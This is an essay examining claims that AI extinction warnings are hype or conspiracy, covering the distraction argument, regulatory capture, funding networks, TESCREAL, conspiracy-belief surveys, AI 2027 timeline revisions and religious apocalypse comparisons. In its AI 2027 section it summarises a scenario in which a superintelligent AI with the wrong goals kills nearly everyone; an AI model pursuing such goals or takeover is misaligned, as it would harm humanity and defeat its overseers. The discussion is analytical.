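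Part of the complaint is about who gets heard. Schneier on Security (2023) contrasts "doomsayers", who imagine humans enslaved as in *The Matrix*, with "reformers", who point to low-paid contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI. Reformers such as Safiya Umoja Noble and Cathy O'Neil had been writing about discrimination by algorithms for years. Many leading reformers are women, people of colour or LGBTQ people. If journalists and ministers consult technology executives about extinction instead of reformers like Noble, they will hear less about discrimination.

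The most careful examination of the argument is by Swoboda and colleagues, who rebuilt it from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. In their version it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment in AI; (b) it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves; (c) it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks; and (d) it leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
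2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction for the rise in generative AI funding, which grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. The extra money could also pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. AI executives were prominent in policy debates, but academics and civil society groups also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates too, and those at tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks.

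Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would make little sense if it wanted to publicise those risks. Politicians also kept working on present harms. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

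The second premise is that attention to one risk takes attention away from others. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, judging by Google searches and funding for ethics organisations. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing about a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. Overall, they judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

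That verdict is slightly too strong. Steady interest in AI ethics doesn't rule out distraction, since interest might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. Newsom's veto is also an awkward example, because he objected that the bill concentrated on the biggest models and overlooked smaller ones that could be just as disruptive, which is close to what the critics of extinction talk were saying. One of the researchers also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. But it is up to the critics to support their claim about cause and effect, and they have offered little evidence that concern for present harms fell. Experiments can test part of the claim directly by measuring whether people who read about extinction then care less about bias or job losses.

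The distraction argument passes Dow's test easily because it concerns effects. Some versions also allege intent, as when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru called the extinction narrative a diversion tactic used by people who invest heavily in AI. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, critics on the left popularised the idea that Big Tech uses extinction talk to distract the public, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later put forward versions of it. Lennard suggests intent less directly, calling September 2026 "a suspicious time" for the warnings because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. But the technology industry nearly always faces some criticism, so almost any date would look suspicious. The timing would count as evidence only if someone showed that the warnings cluster around bad news for the companies more than chance would predict.

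### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In arguments about AI, people mostly use the term to mean that large companies ask for rules that small ones can't afford to follow. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* makes the standard objection that red tape favours established companies with compliance departments over "scrappy start-ups". If a safety audit cost $5 million a year, for example, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, while a start-up with ten employees might close.

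This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere. A company might believe that safety audits prevent disasters and also be pleased that its rivals can't afford them. Evidence that a rule would help Anthropic is therefore a good reason to read the rule carefully, but it does little to show that Anthropic invented the danger.

The companies' lobbying is the best evidence against the simple claim that they promote extinction warnings to get rules that keep start-ups out. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed. The Obsolete Newsletter describes it as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the US. The bill was aimed at the largest models, which start-ups mostly can't afford to train, so it would have been a poor way to keep them out. The claim also doesn't fit Zuckerberg's behaviour in 2014, when he reportedly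 invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were doing the world harm.

A company can still oppose one law and want another. Executives who fight strict rules while recommending that the industry regulate itself are doing what the capture explanation predicts. The explanation is therefore worth testing on particular proposals, by checking who wrote the rule, who would pay for it, and whether the companies supported it once it had penalties attached. Someone who treats support for a rule as attempted capture and opposition as proof that the warnings were fake isn't testing the explanation, because they would count either response against the companies.

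*Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (Strom, 2026) shows how the argument can turn into a claim about a plot. Strom, a conservative commentator, first claims that OpenAI and Anthropic want an "industry cartel" that would be too big to fail and would save them from financial ruin. This economic claim could be checked against the companies' accounts. He then adds that Democrats will rescue the companies in exchange for deciding what AI presents as reality, which would require a secret bargain between the companies and the party. He also compares the fear to the "COVID playbook". Strom does think that AI is dangerous in some ways, and his first example is totalitarian control of information.

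### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes what Sacks alleged as a "$1 billion plot", supposedly funded by rich supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the time and money available.

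In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) traces the effective altruism movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Some supporters concluded that preventing human extinction would do more good than almost anything else, and many of them went to work on AI safety, often at the leading AI companies.

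Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Bankman-Fried. She says they gave more than $1 billion in total. The largest donor by far was Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy. She concludes that this is "a top down" movement with no grassroots.

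It is fair to criticise the concentration of money, because a few donors can decide which research gets done and which experts have the time to brief politicians. The donors may also have had a financial interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and that critics accuse the movement of promoting regulation that would favour the company. Anthropic replied that AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) describes an effort to spread content about the dangers of AI across the internet, including viral videos. Political groups on the other side, which have Silicon Valley money, want fewer restrictions on AI, and Sacks has since launched a group of this kind.

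But Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion total includes research, so it doesn't measure spending on propaganda. Open Philanthropy paid for technical work on AI safety as well as policy work. The foundation told Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the network is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claims. The organisations on the map use similar language, but that doesn't show that anyone coordinates them. Funding can also result from belief in the risk, since a billionaire who already fears AI will naturally fund others who do.

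Sacks argued that the money changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the US. The two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, so the gap can't show what effect the donations had. If the donors had shaped opinion, people would probably worry most about the danger the donors paid to publicise. Adelstein points out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs instead, and the gloomiest groups of Reddit posts in early 2026 were about jobs and machine-generated spam.

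It is easy to check that large donors exist. Weiss-Blatt could draw her map because so much of the information is public, which counts against the idea of a secret plot. According to Roytburg, Sacks makes the stronger claim that public distrust isn't organic at all. That claim doesn't account for people who dislike AI because it took their job. If his supporters replied that the donors must have planted that fear too, they would be using the theory to dismiss the best evidence against it.

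### A pretext for global control

The New American, a conservative magazine that also runs the video series "Behind the Deep State", raised the possibility of a scheme twice within a week. Kyrylenko (2026), in *The “Rogue AI” Scare*, asked whether the scare was a threat, hype or a "New Globalist Push". Five days later, Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, noted that experts had been warning of extinction for more than a decade and asked, "Is it an excuse for global control?" Both headlines are questions that allow that the danger may be real. Trump was more definite, calling attempts to limit AI and data centers a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, but Dow points out in The Skeptic that he offered no evidence of such a plot.

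The suspicion has some basis, because many people who issue the warnings want international limits on what companies and governments may build. If an AI built anywhere could kill people everywhere, national laws won't be enough. Enforcing international limits might require inspectors, control over the supply of chips and a good deal of surveillance. People who distrust international bodies have sensible reasons to object, and they don't need a theory about secret motives to do so, because the campaigners ask for these powers openly.

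The pretext explanation includes the further claim that the danger is an excuse and control is the real aim. Internal documents in which campaigners admit that they don't believe in the risk would support this claim, as would campaigners rejecting a safety measure that worked without giving anyone new powers. Without such evidence, the explanation rests on campaigners' calls for a global response to a global disaster, which sincere people would also make. The long history of the warnings gives the theory little support, since the plotters would have had to start when almost nobody was listening.

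### The TESCREAL critique

In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed an explanation in which the warnings are mostly sincere. They coined the term TESCREAL, which Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an especially optimistic form of transhumanism, singularitarians expect runaway technological progress, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism means giving the prevention of existential risks priority over short-term causes.

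Gebru and Torres treat the people racing to build superintelligence and the people terrified of it as overlapping subcultures that grew out of the same traditions. On this view, both groups assume that superintelligence is coming and will decide humanity's future, and a person who doesn't share those assumptions has little reason to accept either the promise or the threat.

Effective altruists work at the companies whose products they fear, and their donors invested in Anthropic. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres is a critic with inside knowledge, who discussed the movement with colleagues at Cambridge's centre for existential risk in 2019. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that the rationalist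 community's history of abuse, race science and sympathy for autocracy matters now that its former members are asking the public to trust them about AI.

This history is a good reason to be careful about whom to trust, but it can't show that the warnings are false. People can reach a true conclusion through a strange subculture, and some of those giving the warnings came to their views by other routes. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for example, made their names in neural networks, and The Obsolete Newsletter cites Bengio as someone without an obvious interest in exaggerating the risk.

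The label also covers so many views that it predicts little. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, several sources report that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill us all and has dismissed efforts to prevent this as "speciesist". Page and a campaigner for a ban on superintelligence may share some assumptions about the future but want opposite things.

The TESCREAL critique isn't a conspiracy theory, since people can spread an ideology in books and on public forums without any secret plan. It would become hard to refute if its supporters classified everyone who fears extinction as a TESCREAList for that fear alone, because nobody who shared the fear could then count as independent of the ideology.

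### What people's actions say about their motives

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up to make it than when it brings in money. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The denial is very weak evidence by itself, because somebody carrying out a marketing stunt would say the same, but his resignation is stronger evidence.

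How much more depends on what Coxon gave up. Tenbarge notes that he had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. Duncan writes that he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Both accounts can be true, because Duncan's three years include the time at OpenAI. A short stay at Anthropic makes Coxon a weaker witness to what its staff believe, but it doesn't mean he was pretending.

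Private remarks are also useful evidence, since they don't help sell a product. An employee at one of the leading companies told The Obsolete Newsletter that he or she had discussed the founders' views "in very private settings" and that "usually it's quite a genuine concern". The source is one anonymous person who works in the industry, but the account agrees with the journalist's other reporting.

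*Why They Disagree*, the study of podcast guests' arguments, compared 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. This looks like an ordinary disagreement between experts, and it doesn't require either side to be lying. The evidence is indirect, however, because the study analyses only what the guests said and couldn't detect a guest who argued well for a position they didn't hold.

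Someone who warns about AI can also be both sincere and self-interested. A founder may have been frightened of AI in 2015, started a company to build it safely, discovered that fear attracts talented employees, and still be frightened.

### AI as the instrument of the plot

In another group of theories, AI is real and dangerous, and powerful people are using it against everyone else. *From term papers to bunkers* describes YouTube channels claiming that global elites plan to wait in luxury bunkers while a catastrophe kills 75% of humanity, and then use AI to rule the survivors. Other theories are about surveillance, or planned unemployment that would make citizens depend on a basic income. *Attitudes towards AI*, a study of personality, mentions the belief that people in power want to replace certain individuals with intelligent machines.

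These theories usually start from something true. Governments do use AI for surveillance, companies do hope to automate jobs, and some billionaires have bought bunkers. The theories present these separate facts as stages of one plan. *From term papers to bunkers* points out that much of the material is old. In the 1950s people feared that computers would bring about a technocratic dictatorship, and later theories featured black helicopters, government detention camps and chips for tracking people.

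Dow suggests in The Skeptic that conspiracy theories appeal to people who want to make sense of uncertainty, feel in control and belong to a group, and that AI stirs up all three needs. Even the people building the most advanced systems disagree about what will happen next. A secret plan may be a frightening explanation, but it at least implies that somebody knows what will happen.

### How many people believe in AI plots

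No representative survey appears to have measured what share of the public believes that elites are using AI for depopulation or planned unemployment. Psychologists have instead measured how strongly people agree with lists of statements, some about plots and others about more ordinary worries. The results are average scores, mostly from volunteers or paid online participants.

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, ran four studies with 1,897 people in all. In the first, 300 Americans rated ten statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Five statements described conspiracies by humans, and five described conspiracies by AI systems. The average rating was 3.17, on the disagreeing side of the midpoint of 4. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants would have been above the midpoint. That isn't the share who believe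 in a plot, because ordinary news coverage could lead a person to agree with one of the statements, that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly and infringe their privacy.

People who suspected humans of using AI for bad ends also tended to suspect AI itself. The correlation was 0.78 out of a maximum of 1, so Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds of suspicion into a single score. This overlap makes it harder to distinguish fear of a human plot from fear of a machine takeover, because many people apparently have both fears or neither.

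The other three studies were experiments. In one, 400 people read about ShopWise, an invented AI that recommends products in a shopping app. The descriptions varied independently in whether ShopWise needed instructions from users and whether it served the users' interests or the developers'. Participants then rated statements such as the claim that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information in order to control society.

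| Description of ShopWise | Average conspiracy score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Works without users' instructions | 3.74 |
| Needs users' instructions | 2.83 |
| Serves the developers' interests | 3.61 |
| Serves the users' interests | 2.97 |

An experiment with an invented banking chatbot produced smaller differences in the same direction. When the researchers repeated the shopping study with American and Chinese participants, the average score rose by 0.70 when the AI worked without instructions and by 0.75 when it served the developers. Americans scored higher overall. People in China may hesitate to agree with statements that accuse governments, which could explain some of the gap.

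The extinction argument describes AI in much the same terms as the two more suspicious versions of ShopWise, as a system that acts on its own and doesn't share people's interests. Hearing the argument might make some people more receptive to theories about plots, even though it involves no plotters. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, and findings about a shopping app may not apply to a superintelligence.

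A second scale has a problem with how it defines conspiracy belief. In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 788 volunteers in Turkey, recruited through social media and internet forums, with an average age of 25. On a scale from 1 to 5, women averaged 3.73 and men 3.56, both above the midpoint of 3. These averages may overstate belief in conspiracies, because the pool of statements used to build the scale included the prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence and become capable of ruling humans. Many AI researchers would recognise this forecast, and it involves no secret plan. Another statement in the pool, that a handful of people will be the power behind an AI-controlled world order, is much closer to a conspiracy theory.

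The scores suggest that the scale partly measures worry. They correlated more strongly with anxiety about AI taking jobs (0.65) than with belief in general conspiracy theories (0.51), such as a cover-up of contact with aliens. Participants with a graduate education also scored higher than those who had finished only high school, although analytical thinkers are usually less inclined to believe in conspiracies. A graduate student who worries about AI and has read Bostrom could therefore score high without suspecting a conspiracy.

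## AI timelines, prophecy and religious apocalypse

Forecasts about AI can also sound like prophecies because many of them include a date. The original date is usually for when a technology will arrive, but after a few retellings it can become the date of the end of the world.

### How a probability becomes a doomsday

Suppose an invented forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030, and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives by then. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10%. The forecast might then travel like this:

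| Version | What it has lost |
|---|---|
| "There's a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and, if it comes by then, a 20% chance of catastrophe." | Nothing |
| "There's a 10% chance that a superintelligence built by 2030 causes a catastrophe." | The two separate guesses, so readers can't tell which one they disagree with |
| "Expert sees 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030." | The possibility that the machine arrives by 2030 and the catastrophe comes years later |
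| "AI could wipe us out by 2030, expert warns." | The number, and every catastrophe short of extinction |
| "AI will kill us by 2030." | The 90% chance that this doesn't happen |

An editor could defend most of these steps, since something with a 10% chance "could" happen. But the last version is a prophecy, and it will be wrong if humanity is still alive on 1 January 2031, which is what the forecaster expected. The 10% is also only part of the forecaster's p(doom), because it leaves out any superintelligence that arrives after 2030.

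Surviving until 2031 would also be weak evidence about who was right. Suppose that any catastrophe would happen by 2030, and that the forecaster puts the chance at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. The forecaster then gives survival a 90% chance and the sceptic gives it 99.9%, so survival would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.11. The arrival date of superintelligence is a better test. If the forecaster gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and the sceptic gave it 5%, its absence would favour the sceptic by a factor of 1.9.

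### What AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the near future, is the best-known case of a forecast turning into a doomsday prophecy. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. His co-authors included the blogger Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland, who has an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research, and each generation of AI helps build the next. By March 2027 its AI writes code better than the best human programmers. By August it does all AI research better than people, and in December it becomes superintelligent. In the "race" ending, the company continues with a system that has the wrong goals, and the AI kills everyone by mid-2030, while the alternative "slowdown" ending is more hopeful.

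The authors called 2027 their "modal" year for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning the single most likely one, but they did not think it would probably arrive that year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance it would have arrived, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and 2029 and 2030 10% each, with the rest spread over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that superintelligence does not arrive that year, and the median is 2030.

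According to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the project began but had slipped to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander reasonably suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", but readers saw the title first. The Week's headline *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* treated the year as a deadline, though even in the scenario's race ending most people live until 2030.

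### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. In January 2026 it published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of its authors' forecasts. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI, with the April 2026 row worked out from a later update.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
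| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart when they published the scenario, so the group never had a single date to abandon. Some of the early figures are rough reconstructions.

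The move to later dates came mostly from better modelling. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mainly because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. Lifland's own forecast for that milestone was highly uncertain, with a 10% chance of it arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2085 or never.

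Journalists covered this as a postponed apocalypse. *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which the Irish Examiner reprinted from The Guardian, did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". Nothing like that happens in the scenario that month. Sheridan took one of the scenario's two endings, dated it three years too early and left out the uncertainty, much as in the invented example.

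The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had compared its old most likely year with its new median, and had attributed results from Lifland's settings of the model to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years on a like-for-like comparison. The group conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both men moved their medians back toward the present by about a year and a half because AI had got better at coding faster than they expected. They relied heavily on data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. Kokotajlo had thought this length doubled every five and a half months, and now thought it doubled every four.

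In August the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also listed incorrect predictions. In the scenario China merges its AI projects into a national effort, which had apparently not happened, and the survey measure the project had chosen for public attention to AI showed no increase.

A much bigger revision followed on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All the authors now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would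 probably arrive in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and called for a pause.

The headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, kept the uncertainty in its claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected reactions from people who were bringing their own dates forward and from many sceptics. The blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) was less impressed, and began *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* by announcing that the prophets "have updated their timelines". Moving their dates earlier now made the forecasters look like zealots, although they had already looked discredited for moving them later.

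### When it is sound to move the date

Forecasters sometimes have to move a date even if they've made no mistake. A newborn girl might expect to live to about 80, but a woman who reaches 80 can typically expect to live several more years. In the same way, someone who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and reaches 2030 without it must choose a later median.

A prophet revises a date differently. The American radio preacher Harold Camping announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. When it didn't, he said that a spiritual judgement had taken place and that the physical end would follow on 21 October. He changed the date only after it had failed, and he was as certain of the new one as of the old one. Reinterpreting 21 May as a spiritual event also let him keep his belief despite the evidence.

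The AI Futures Project mostly comes out well in this comparison. Its forecasters moved their dates later when 2027 was still a year or more away, then moved them earlier, and each time gave reasons that outsiders could dispute. They also published the odds their own model had assigned to the evidence that surprised them. Kokotajlo's median date was ten years away in November 2020 and five years away in January 2026, whereas it would have stayed about the same distance away if he were always postponing the same event.

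But some of the group's habits make its forecasts harder to prove wrong. It has forecast several milestones that readers can easily confuse: a "superhuman coder", an "automated coder", a "superhuman AI researcher" and an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Since August 2026 its forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes sense for a group that wants governments to intervene, but if governments do intervene, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was right. And the November update's subtitle, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, makes a stronger claim than its text.

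A forecast is easier to check if the forecaster or someone else says in advance what would prove it wrong. Anthropic had predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected that prediction to be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027" and asked what probability the company gave it. People worried about AI do check each other's dates, which Camping's followers are not usually remembered for doing.

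### AI futures and apocalyptic religion

Scholars of religion were comparing AI forecasts with the Book of Revelation long before ChatGPT. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robotics and AI by writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who were frustrated by the limits of the body and hoped that people would live on as minds in machines.

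Geraci also claims, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, that such beliefs result from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. This causal claim is harder to establish than a resemblance. Chinese Weibo users discuss existential risk from AI too, though they may have picked up the idea from Western sources.

Geraci was writing about optimists who expected a paradise, which people who warn of extinction do not. *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, extends the comparison to "AI doomers", who in its account imagine superintelligence as a "quasi-magical entity" that outwits and destroys us. According to the essay, AI stories follow the same sequence as many religious ones, in which a period of upheaval must come before a new Eden.

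An anthropologist compared hopeful and fearful visions of the future by attending a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university and reading LessWrong. At the conference, 50 or 60 people, mostly young men, discussed how technology could abolish suffering and death. One speaker told them they had a duty to act and should "not just be writing articles in journals". When the anthropologist suggested that their search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about God, they strongly denied it. On LessWrong, the anthropologist found despair instead. The anthropologist concluded that anxiety about the present drove both groups and that both borrowed patterns from religion.

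AI extinction warnings share two features with religious apocalypse, imminence and total transformation. *AI 2027* has both, although Lifland's 2021 median of 2060 was hardly imminent. The saved remnant, the small group of the faithful who survive, fits the warnings badly because joining the right group won't save anyone. In the race ending, according to the passage Wennerberg quotes, biological weapons kill almost everyone and drones kill the surviving "preppers in bunkers".

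Wennerberg finds more religion in the ending the AI Futures Project prefers. In its later scenario, *AI 2040*, people delay superintelligence until they think it's safe, then hold an "End Of The World Party" on the night they hand over control. Wennerberg compares this to waiting for salvation from a machine god, and notes that a plan to stop building AI gets only a few short paragraphs. This is a persuasive reading of how the authors imagine the future, but it doesn't settle whether their preferred plan is wise.

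The clearest difference between AI extinction warnings and religious apocalypse is that AI warnings give probabilities, while the Book of Revelation presents its events as certain. AI warnings also call for people to prevent the disaster, but this difference is less clear, because religious prophets often warned people so that they would change. Jonah told Nineveh that it had 40 days left, the city repented, and God spared it. Apocalyptic writers more often treat the end as fixed and tell believers to endure it. In this respect, someone who warns of extinction and campaigns for a treaty is more like Jonah than John, who wrote Revelation.

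Resemblances between AI warnings and religious apocalypse cannot show whether AI is dangerous. People who had read Revelation also worried about nuclear weapons, which were a real danger.

### What other people's failed predictions imply

A simpler objection is that people have predicted the end of the world before and been wrong. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*, an Issues & Insights editorial from 11 September 2026, makes this argument against Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic. It compares Coxon with Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1970 that 100–200 million people a year would starve over the next decade, with Jimmy Carter, who warned in 1977 about running out of oil, and with the climate activist Greta Thunberg. A user reposted the editorial the same day on Free Republic, a conservative forum.

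Ehrlich's forecast failed badly, but the other examples are weaker. Carter said that the world "could" use up its proven reserves by the end of the 1980s if demand kept rising by 5% a year. Thunberg was passing on a warning she attributed to a climate scientist, which gave five years as the deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not for extinction. The editorial also opens by quoting Coxon as saying that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade", but his post, as Fortune (2026) quotes it, reported that the people building AI believe it "could". The editorial thus retold its opponents' claims in some of the ways shown in the table.

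Better examples would be easy to find in the Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses that the Social Science Research Council essay cites. Someone who knew nothing about AI except that it was the latest entry on the list should start out very doubtful.

How much readers should doubt warnings of AI extinction depends on the evidence besides past failed predictions. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one doom warning in 200 is true, which makes the odds 1 to 199, and that the specific evidence about AI is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds become 10 to 199, or a probability of about 5%. The failed predictions lower this probability a lot, and without them the same evidence might have been alarming. But 5% is still far too high to dismiss when the outcome is human extinction. A reader who thinks the evidence about AI is worthless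 should stay at half a percent.

Nobody would be left to record a correct extinction forecast, so any list of past ones will contain only failures, whether the true danger is large or small. This doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed forecasts, because people would have noticed the famines he predicted. Lists of failed warnings also leave out smaller disasters that experts did foresee, such as the flooding of New Orleans in 2005.

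The reasons predictions failed matter more than the number of failures. Ehrlich extended a trend in population and underestimated how quickly farmers would grow more food. His mistake ought to worry anyone who extends trends in AI, as several calculations in the November 2026 update do. A critic can ask what might upset these forecasts as better wheat upset Ehrlich's, perhaps a shortage of chips or data. A dozen failed readings of Revelation don't raise a similar question, because nobody forecasts AI by calculating dates from scripture.

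AI forecasters' own record is the most relevant, and it contains large errors in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Lifland admits having "badly underestimated" AI's progress in mathematics around 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overestimated that year's progress, though its author didn't think they should change their minds much because of this.

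Kokotajlo's record is better than most. In 2021 he predicted that AI would improve by reasoning in steps and that the US would restrict chip exports, though he expected the restrictions about a year and a half later than they came. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that, according to Astral Codex Ten, did not happen. Alexander, who is Kokotajlo's co-author, wrote "He got it all right" but then listed exceptions. One good set of forecasts is some reason to take the next one seriously, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

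### What feeds the "cult" label

The editorial's title calls people who warn about AI a doomsday cult. The label draws on the religious comparison and on some strange events in and around the LessWrong community.

The most notorious idea behind it is Roko's basilisk, which a LessWrong member called Roko proposed in 2010. Roko imagined a future superintelligence devoted to doing as much good as possible. Each day's delay in building it would mean deaths it could have prevented, so it would want people in the past to have hurried. It might therefore punish those who knew it was possible and didn't help, by tormenting simulated copies of them. On this reasoning, merely hearing the argument puts you at risk, so the idea is named after a mythical monster that kills people who look at it.

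Other members recognised a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that it's prudent to believe in God in case hell is real. Another obvious objection is that once the machine exists, torturing anybody can't make it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky said that the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage" and banned the subject, which made it famous. The story makes the forum look like a place where clever people frightened themselves with a hell they had invented. But it has little to do with the extinction warnings, and its practical implication is the opposite of theirs, because the basilisk argument gives people a reason to build superintelligence as fast as they can.

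The Zizians were a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, who had been involved in the rationalist community in the San Francisco area and then turned against its leading organisations. Members combined ideas about AI with radical veganism and their own theories of the mind. In 2025 the Associated Press and other news organisations linked the group to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont, including those of an elderly landlord and a US Border Patrol agent. Prosecutors charged several people with murder or other crimes.

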